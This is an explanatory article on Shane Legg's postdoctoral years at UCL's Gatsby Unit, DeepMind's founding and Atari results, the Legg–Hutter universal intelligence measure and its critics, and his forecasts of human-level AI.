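# Shane Legg's time at the UCL Gatsby Unit and his early views on artificial general intelligence

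## From the doctoral thesis to the Gatsby Unit and DeepMind

Shane Legg is a New Zealand machine learning researcher who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London (UCL) before founding DeepMind. Few academics at the time would discuss human-level AI in public. Legg proposed a formal measure of intelligence, published forecasts with dates on his blog and warned that the machines he hoped to build could be dangerous.

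The field calls its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. According to TIME's 2023 profile of Legg, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, his former boss.

Legg trained in mathematics and wrote a master's thesis at the University of Auckland on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction. He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, including Goertzel's start-up Webmind. In those years he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which argues that computing power will keep growing exponentially, and concluded that human-level AI might arrive within a few decades. This persuaded him to return to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for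 Artificial Intelligence Research, in Lugano, Switzerland.

Legg wrote the thesis alone, though parts of it rest on papers he wrote with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. The speaker biographies from 2009 and 2010 and TIME all name Hutter as the supervisor. They are probably right, although the university's notice, USI's *Shane Legg is among the TIME 100 most influential people in AI* (2023), says he earned the doctorate "with Professor Schmidhuber", meaning Jürgen Schmidhuber, a director of IDSIA. The thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organisation concerned with making advanced AI safe. Legg also received a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. He stayed in Lugano for a postdoctoral fellowship in finance before moving to London.

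The dates of the London post are uncertain. A listing for a public talk, posted on Upcoming (2009) on 18 October, places Legg at the Gatsby Unit, as does Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), the announcement of a seminar on 10 March 2010. Neither gives the date he started or left. DeepMind's incorporation in September 2010 suggests, but doesn't prove, that he left around then.

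### What the Gatsby Unit studied

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit opened at UCL in 1998 with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as its first director. According to the Gatsby foundation, its original aim was to build "computationally sound models of the way that the brain computes". In practice, some members wrote mathematical theories of what neurons do, while others developed statistical methods for machine learning. The unit's description of its PhD programme lists reinforcement learning alongside neural dynamics and Bayesian statistics. By December 2009 Legg's supervisor there was Peter Dayan, who had done much to connect reinforcement learning with the brain.

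In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. Rewards often come late, which makes it hard to tell which earlier event led to them. Temporal difference learning deals with this by learning at every step from the difference between predicted and received reward, without waiting for the final outcome.

Suppose that a tone sounds, a light follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. The learner keeps a prediction V of the reward still to come, one for the tone and one for the light, and both start at 0. At each step it computes an error:

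δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received on that step. The learner then moves V(now) by some fraction of δ, say one half. (The general formula also shrinks V(next) slightly, so that distant rewards count for less.)

On the first run, the step from tone to light gives δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. The step from light to juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(light) rises to 0.5. On the second run, the step from tone to light gives δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so V(tone) rises to 0.25, although no juice arrived on that step. The juice now produces an error of only 0.5, and V(light) rises to 0.75. With repetition, credit for the juice passes back to the tone, both predictions approach 1, and both errors approach 0.

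Dopamine neurons appeared to carry this error. In the 1990s the physiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in monkeys and found that they fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the neurons fired the burst at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice did not follow the cue, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due. In the trained learner above, an expected drop of juice gives an error of 0 and a missing one gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The burst at the cue corresponds to the jump in prediction from 0 to 1 when the tone sounds without warning. The theorists who worked out this match included Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski.

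### The brain as a design for AGI

At the end of his first year among neuroscientists, Legg summarized what he had learned in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), his annual blog post on the prospects for AI. He argued that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer and that the open question was algorithms. He thought the brain already offered the outline of an answer, which he called "a fairly sensible looking AGI design": layered representations of perception and action at different time scales, a separate system for precisely timed movement, and reinforcement learning underneath.

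The reinforcement learning part looked nearly solved to Legg. It was a kind of temporal difference learning, but the evidence was split over which kind. Some supported Q-learning, which scores each action by assuming that the best available action will follow. Some supported Sarsa, which uses the action the learner actually takes next. Other evidence supported an actor-critic arrangement, in which one component predicts reward and another uses the prediction errors to adjust behaviour. Legg expected an answer within a year or so.

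He also listed features that an engineer might want in such a system and that the brain seemed to have. The brain generates internal rewards for informative cues, and it keeps track of uncertainty and of changes in its surroundings. It can also work in two modes, a "model-based" one that plans with an internal picture of the world and a "model-free" one that relies on values learned from past experience. Legg reported that leading experts had told him they already had a good idea of how reinforcement learning in the brain works.

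Legg called the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles perception and much of thought, "the really tough nut to crack". More detailed wiring diagrams were on the way, but he doubted that wiring alone would explain much. Researchers had limited means of observing the cortex at work, and even with better ones they would struggle to turn their observations into a useful theory. He therefore expected research on the cortex to contribute little to AGI for at least five years.

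Legg guessed that machine learning would be first to produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" strong enough to fill the role of cortex in an AGI, and that it would do so within ten years. A generative model learns the structure of its input well enough to produce or predict more of the same. His candidates included deep belief networks, which stack layers that each learn to model the layer below, and slow feature analysis, which finds the aspects of a signal that change slowly.

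In the comments under the post, one reader objected that a fair amount of neuroscience reading had turned up nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg replied that many people had told him over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but that its important role in the brain was "a good hint" that it could be part of a working design. As such hints accumulate, he wrote, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially".

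If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten independent hints leave about one in a thousand. But hints from the same brain system are hardly independent, and they don't show how difficult the remaining part is. Legg's account has this weakness because nearly all his hints concerned reinforcement learning, while the largest unknown was cortex. The argument does hold against the people who had told him that reinforcement learning was irrelevant, since the brain is a general intelligence and evidently uses it.

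Legg had put 90% of his probability for human-level AI into a window of less than twenty years, and Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term consequences of AI, asked him why equally able people disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed all three of the relevant fields: theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power. The very few he had asked gave estimates roughly like his own, though he conceded that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked.

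Shulman then said that Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who had deep expertise in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right", Legg replied. He added that Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which studies the mind through behaviour and models of reasoning. Legg did not expect that field to help much. When Shulman asked how much of it he had read, Legg admitted he had not read a lot, but said that what he had seen struck him as shaky, "almost like philosophy rather than science". He thought the solid answers came from machine learning and neuroscience.

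That is a weak reason to set aside an expert's disagreement. Still, Legg was right about the general kind of system, a learned model. The large language models that appeared about ten years later are generative models of sequences, and they owe far more to machine learning than to theories of human reasoning. He was wrong about which methods would lead to them, since they did not grow out of the ones on his list.

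Legg estimated that even a brief outline of the relevant neuroscience would fill a twenty-page journal paper. There was a suggestion that he write one in 2010 with neuroscientists from the unit, but he had too many other things to do, and in the comments he was still telling himself to start on the notes. It is unclear whether his time at Gatsby led to any publication. Hassabis and three colleagues published a review of this general kind in 2017, but Legg was not an author.

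### Hassabis and the founding of DeepMind

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he turned to neuroscience. His Academia Europaea CV lists a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at UCL from 2005 to 2009, followed by a joint fellowship at UCL, MIT and Harvard, with the Gatsby Unit as his base at UCL. Academic Tree's *University College London*, a user-compiled genealogy of researchers, lists Dayan as his postdoctoral adviser. If that is correct, Legg and Hassabis had the same supervisor.

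According to TIME, Legg met Hassabis, a fellow researcher, in 2009 while working at UCL. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby about his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says they met at an AI safety lecture. The two accounts are compatible.

The digest does not say who gave the lecture. It may have been one of Legg's. He gave a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit in 2009, and on 31 October he spoke at Birkbeck College, also in London, to an audience that Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, put at 50. The Birkbeck programme included the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. There is no evidence that Hassabis attended either talk.

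The third founder, Suleyman, was a progressive activist and a childhood friend of Hassabis. The founders' stated mission was to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then to use it on humanity's other problems. A university would have been an awkward place to pursue this. Legg had written under his December post that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

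The first step was to raise money. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk titled *A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI* at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on the future of AI. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, the talk was a pretext. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he needed a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel invested. The idea appealed to him partly because it was so clearly contrarian, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history, posted on the forum LessWrong.

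Companies House's *Company Overview for DeepMind Technologies Limited* dates the company's incorporation, under the placeholder name Friars 2022 Limited, to 23 September 2010 and its change of name to 15 November. In December the company registered Hassabis as a director and Suleyman as secretary. Legg does not appear in the filings as a director until January 2012, which has no bearing on whether he was a founder.

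### The Atari work

DeepMind's first well-known results came from teaching a program to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The games suited a company looking for general methods because a single program could attempt dozens of different tasks through the same screen and joystick. Volodymyr Mnih and six colleagues described the system in 2013 in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

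The program received the last four screen images, reduced to small greyscale pictures, and the score. A convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, turned the pictures into one number for each possible joystick action: Q, the total future reward to expect after taking it. The training rule was the temporal difference error from the juice example, with actions added:

δ = r + γ · max Q(next screen, any action) − Q(this screen, action taken)

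The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The program mostly chose the action with the highest Q, but sometimes chose a random one so that it kept exploring. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and training on them in order tends to make a network unstable, so the researchers stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, which is called experience replay.

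DeepMind's researchers tested the system on seven games, using the same network and settings for each. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It averaged 168 points in Breakout against the human's 31, but scored only about 2,000 in Q*bert against the human's nearly 19,000. Mind Hacks' *Pwned by a self-learning AI* (2015) describes a system that learned a series of games "to the point of out-performing humans", which is true of fewer than half of the seven. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly because of this work, and agreed to safety conditions as part of the deal.

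A larger study followed in *Nature* in 2015, this time with Legg as a co-author. It covered 49 games and added a second copy of the network, updated only at intervals, to keep the learning targets from shifting constantly. The program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

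The system combined temporal difference learning with a learned network in the role of the cortex, the two halves of Legg's 2009 sketch. The paper compared experience replay to the way the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, replays recent experience during rest. The network learned only what helped to predict the score and had no model of the game to plan with, whereas Legg had expected a generative model.

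## How Legg and Hutter defined and measured intelligence

Scoring one program on dozens of Atari games fits an idea of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter had worked out before Legg came to London. They defined intelligence by how well an agent does across many kinds of task. They published a short description in 2005 and the full argument in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007).

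Legg and Hutter started from psychology. From the 70 or so definitions of intelligence they had collected, they picked ten that seemed to share an outlook, including ones by Alfred Binet, David Wechsler and Robert Sternberg. In all ten, an individual deals with an environment outside itself. The individual can succeed or fail there, which implies a goal. It also has to learn and adapt, which implies that it doesn't fully know the environment in advance. From these features, they informally defined intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

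The ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter chose ones that did. Other definitions list particular abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, names reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter replied that such abilities matter because they help an agent reach its goals. They thought a general definition should leave open which abilities an agent uses, since a machine might have some that humans lack.

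### The formula, part by part

To make the definition mathematical, Legg and Hutter used the framework of reinforcement learning. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent is written as π, which gives the probability of each action after any history of events, and the environment is written as μ, which gives the probability of each observation and reward.

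Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout make up the environment. With fair coins the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the time. With biased coins another guess may be better, and an agent that keeps count of the results will discover this.

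The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another earns 0.2 per round during 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 per round afterwards. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. A discount factor, like the γ in the Atari system, would set the relative weight of early and late rewards, but any fixed factor limits how far ahead an agent needs to look. At 0.95 the limit is about 20 rounds. Legg and Hutter instead allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then determines how much early and late rewards count, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

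They wanted the widest possible range of environments, so they included every environment that a computer program can describe, even those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They weighted them by simplicity instead, using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

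Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ with bounded reward

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward people for following it. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight means that agents that expect simple patterns do better on average. The weight depends on how simple an environment is rather than how easy it is, so an immensely complicated world that gives full reward whatever the agent does still gets a tiny weight.

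Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low under this formula because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. A crude program that only records which actions have tended to bring reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score. Because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

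AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score by construction. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−K) and by how well it predicted that experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Υ is that same expected reward, calculated before the agent has seen anything. Another agent may beat AIXI in a particular environment, but not on the weighted total. Hutter devised AIXI first, and he and Legg derived Υ from an AIXI-based ranking of agents, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. The case for Υ must rest on the informal definition and on whether the formula ranks ordinary agents sensibly.

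### An illustration with three environments

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three invented environments are enough to show how it behaves.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.03125 + 0, or about 0.119. Agent B scores 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.03125 + 1 × 0.00098, or about 0.092. A has the higher score, although B does far better in two of the three environments. B's perfect result in the third environment adds less than a thousandth of a point.

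Another reference machine might have a shorter program for the second environment than for the first. If this swaps the two environments' complexities, B scores higher, about 0.129 to 0.053, even though neither agent has changed.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every object. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition of intelligence need not be a practical test of it, and compared the case with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularities, while statisticians check real sequences for a finite list of them. If passing those checks were the definition of randomness, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. This is a good defence of Υ as a definition, but it leaves open whether any workable test comes close to it.

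The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But adding ten bits to K divides an environment's weight by 1,024, and in the illustration a two-bit shift reversed the ranking. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

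Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of weights can give AIXI a score near zero. An environment could give no reward forever after the first action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. The weights can be chosen so that this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", some choice of weights brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

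AIXI can also perform badly if its own reference machine is a bad one. It may then assign such a high probability to being punished for leaving a fixed routine that it never leaves it, and so never finds evidence to the contrary. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. But their proofs concern machines designed to cause these problems, and don't show how much scores would vary among machines a researcher might reasonably choose.

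*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It endorses judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The IQ-test example is indeed weak support, because it shows that people regard using the razor as intelligent, which doesn't establish that the environments a machine will meet favour short programs.

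Another doubt is whether every goal can be expressed as a reward. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because some machines, like dogs, cannot understand a task explained in words, but a tester can still reward them for the right behaviour. They admitted that the universe does not provide rewards. In humans the signal is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with full control of its own reward could set it to the maximum, which they compared to taking drugs. They wrote that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world, but they included this in the environment for convenience.

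That explains where the reward could come from, but it doesn't prove that a single number can capture every goal, nor did Legg and Hutter try to prove this. Rewards also make it less clear what a test measures, since an agent may score badly because it never worked out the task.

Legg and Hutter's definition also leaves out how much computation an agent uses. Other researchers include it, such as the AI researcher Pei Wang, whose definition appears beside theirs in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). He describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter answered that if a rat had human abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They accepted that a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well. Leike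 and Hutter later proved that a finite table of AIXI's early moves can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Such a table would be far too large to build, so anyone who wants to make a machine needs a second measure, which Legg and Hutter described as intelligence per unit of computation.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong thing to measure because developers can raise it with more training data. He describes a program that stores a dense sample of the situations in a video game, with a good action for each, and looks up the nearest match. Given unlimited data, it would master the game but be useless for anything else. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play. Five beat top players at the game, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable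 ways to defeat it. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks.

This objection is stronger against game benchmarks than against Υ. Legg and Hutter themselves pointed out that nobody can train an agent in advance for every computable environment, and that an agent that learns slowly misses reward while it learns. But Υ isn't reduced for what an agent knows at the start, so the two definitions conflict over the look-up table, which would score near the top without learning anything.

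Chollet also called universal intelligence "conceptually unsound" as a goal for AI. He thinks human intelligence is specialised, much as the human body is. People are good at finding the shortest route between a handful of points, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest. He therefore thinks researchers must first choose which tasks matter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, accepts that the measure could be restricted to tasks of human interest, though AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit. Chollet's own approach has the opposite weakness of being too narrow. He proposed to test intelligence with a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure skill at one class of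 puzzle.

Chollet and Legg do agree about the Turing test, in which a machine passes if human judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Both think it avoids the question of what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter called it a test of "humanness", because a machine has to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass. They cited a case in which a judge took a person for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Their measure, Υ, requires no judges and gives a continuous score rather than a pass or a fail, but the Turing test has the advantage that people can run it.

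### Two attempts to make the theory practical

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that a computer could run. Legg presented the work in a talk in October 2009. AIXI is defined to predict with every program that fits its experience and to search every possible future, both of which are impossible in practice. For prediction, the researchers substituted context tree weighting, which predicts each new bit of experience from the most recent bits by combining a huge number of small models, with more weight on the simpler ones. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more effort on the promising ones. The agent ran 500 simulations for each decision.

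They tested the agent, called MC-AIXI, on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns a reward of 10, and opening the other brings a penalty of 100. Listening brings a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time, so a good agent has to learn to listen before opening a door. Other problems included noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby walls and whatever is in a straight line from it.

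In the extended version, dated December 2010, MC-AIXI matched or beat two rival learning algorithms on every problem. This showed that the theory could guide the design of a working agent, though for most of the problems a programmer who knew the rules could easily calculate the best policy. An important difference from AIXI was how the agent explored. AIXI explores whenever doing so is worthwhile, but planning far enough ahead to judge this was impractical, so Veness and colleagues made their agent take random actions during training.

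The second attempt was a test that Legg and Veness (2011) called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. By then Legg gave his affiliation as DeepMind. The test generates random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, plus one they added to produce random values. Each program serves as an environment that reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so a plain average over the sample favours simple environments without anyone having to calculate K. The test runs each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

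They compared six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for each except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. an agent that acted at random
2. one that tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations
3. basic Q-learning
4. Q-learning that also passes credit back to earlier steps
5. a variant of this, by Hutter and Legg, that adjusts its own learning rate
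6. MC-AIXI

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its richer model of the world took longer to learn. Its score rose steadily when it searched more before each decision, but looking further back in its history seemed to stop helping beyond a certain depth.

The ranking also held when Legg and Veness changed details of the reference machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape. This is some evidence that the worst cases are not typical, but all the variants were versions of one language, BF. They acknowledged that BF was a single data point, though it was also the first and only machine they had tried. They did not test any people. In a related test by other researchers, humans had done no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness thought this was because the random structure of the test's environments suited algorithms.

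### From the formula to human yardsticks

Legg's later work on measurement still emphasised generality but used humans as the standard. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers, grades systems separately on performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the scale as six levels, from "no AI" at level 0 to "superhuman", better than all humans, at level 5. Level 4, "virtuoso", requires a system to match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Deep Blue counts as virtuoso but narrow. Its Υ score would be a single low number, which hides how well it plays chess.

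Other researchers have since proposed numerical scores. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as their standard and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. They average a system's results in ten areas, including mathematics, memory and speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scores 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 58%. Weighting is a problem here too, and it is easier to see. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that 90% on speed adds nine points to the total even if the system scores zero on storing long-term memories, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent.

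In 2007 Legg and Hutter judged that tests made for humans were unlikely to be adequate for machines. They thought such tests were too centred on people and too easy to pass with a bundle of special-purpose programs. Legg has since moved closer to human-based tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), on which Legg is the last author, draws on psychology and neuroscience to describe AI systems in terms of human cognitive abilities. The framework still lacked many of the tests it needed, and Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build them in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

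Researchers still use the formula in theoretical work. Genewein and colleagues informally define AGI as a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything. They use Υ to explain why intelligence forms a continuum, with AIXI at its upper end, but they describe this use as "not literal" and don't calculate any scores.

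## When Legg expected human-level AI

Legg based his forecasts of human-level AI on an argument about computing power and the brain. This argument was separate from his measure of intelligence, which does not predict when machines will reach the human level. He published the forecasts in annual blog posts and repeated them in interviews, and his central date has hardly changed in more than twenty years.

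Legg's fullest early forecast is in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, from December 2009. He wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025, and that he had now tried to be more precise. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the expected value was 2028, and he put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. He said the expected value was later because working through the numbers had shown him that he gave the 2030s enough probability to raise the average, not because he had become more pessimistic.

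Legg has dated the original prediction both to 1999 and, in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to around 2001. Either way, it is older than his doctorate. The later statements differ in form:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Most likely year about 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| June 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050, assuming no wars or disasters and favourable politics and economics |
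| December 2011 | Log-normal distribution with mean 2028 and mode 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war" |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 for "minimal AGI", with "full AGI" three to six years later |

### What a mean of 2028 implies

The mode of a distribution is its most likely value, the median is the point with half the probability on either side, and the mean is the average. If five equally weighted guesses are 2025, 2025, 2026, 2030 and 2039, the mode is 2025, the median is 2026 and the mean is 2029, because the one late guess raises the mean but not the median. Forecasts of new technology are usually skewed this way, since the technology can't arrive before today but may arrive very late. A mean of 2028 therefore implies a better than even chance that the technology arrives by 2028.

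How much better depends on the spread, which Legg did not give in December 2011. His mean and mode are enough to work it out. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The calculation here is a reconstruction, not Legg's own, and it counts time from the start of 2012, so that the mode is 13 years and the mean 16:

mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 13

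mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 16

Dividing the second by the first gives e^(3σ²/2) = 16/13, so σ² = (2/3) ln(16/13) ≈ 0.138 and σ ≈ 0.37. The median is e^μ ≈ 14.9 years, or about the start of 2027. The 10% point is near 2021 and the 90% point near 2036. About 57% of the probability falls before 2028.

Legg's answers of June 2011 were close to the December curve in the middle but much more spread out. In June he gave a 10% chance by 2018 and left 10% for the years after 2050, while the December curve has about 2% by the end of 2018 and less than 1% after 2050. Yet Legg wrote in December that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, so he evidently did not regard the June answers as a new forecast. He may have been giving round numbers in June, or allowing for the chance that his curve was wrong.

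The same method makes sense of the 2009 range, since Legg said a year later that he had used a log-normal then too. Counted from the start of 2010, a log-normal with his mean and mode has 89% of its probability between the start of 2018 and the end of 2036, less than 2% before that range and about 9% after it. Assuming 5% on each side would therefore overstate Legg's confidence that human-level AI would arrive by the end of 2036.

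### The argument from computing power

Legg began the 2009 post with a graph showing that the speed of the world's fastest computer had grown exponentially over the previous 50 years, as measured by LINPACK, a test that times how quickly a machine solves a large set of linear equations. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that such growth could not last another decade, and they had been wrong both times. He predicted that the growth would roughly continue, with speeds reaching about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and passing 10^20 before 2030 even if growth slowed somewhat.

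Ordinary computers were improving too. A PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10^13 operations per second, and Legg had read that weaker versions of these cards trained large deep belief networks around 100 times faster than conventional processors. He therefore concluded that algorithms, rather than computing power, were now the obstacle. Faster computers would still help by speeding up the search for algorithms and making inefficient ones usable.

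The post's conclusion seems to require an estimate of how much computing an AGI needs, but the post doesn't give one. Tim Tyler, a writer on machine intelligence who commented on the post, outlined such an estimate in *How long before superintelligence?*. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared cells in the retina with electronic equipment that did a similar job, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. On such figures, supercomputers would match the brain around 2010 and desktop machines around 2020. Like Legg, Tyler thought software was the obstacle, and his curve also peaked near 2025, though for superintelligence. He told Legg that they seemed to agree to the year. Their agreement is weak corroboration, because both men were reasoning from the same trends.

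Another reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts and that computer hardware seemed to be on the wrong path. Legg replied that energy use rises with the square of a processor's frequency. By that rule, a chip with 100 times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, uses the same energy and does ten times the work, provided the task divides into many small parts. Graphics cards were moving toward many slower cores, and the brain had gone much further, with neurons that fire hundreds of times a second. His answer described the direction of hardware well, and graphics processors later became the standard machines for training neural networks.

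In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked Legg how he had arrived at such a date so early. Legg responded with an argument largely missing from the 2009 post. He had taken from Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* the idea that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use more of both would become more valuable as they grew, so people would have more reason to look for them. Once people found such algorithms, computing and data would become more valuable in turn, which would attract more investment. He estimated from these trends that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected "big things" to start happening around then.

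By 2023 developers were training language models on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), far more than anyone could read. This is the strongest evidence for Legg's reasoning, although his account of it dates from 2023 and may be tidier than what he thought in 2001. The argument gives a good reason to expect scalable algorithms but a weaker reason for the date. A human lifetime of data is a natural marker, but the argument does not show that a machine needs that much rather than a thousand times more. Legg told Patel that the models still lacked a counterpart to episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He thought adding one would take a new architecture as well as greater scale.

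### Shulman's objection and the surveys

Carl Shulman objected that Legg's forecast was too narrow, and asked why equally able people disagreed with him. He argued that Legg needed a good explanation for their different conclusions to put 90% probability on the years from 2018 to 2036. Without that explanation, Shulman thought, Legg should have treated their disagreement as evidence that he might be wrong and widened his range.

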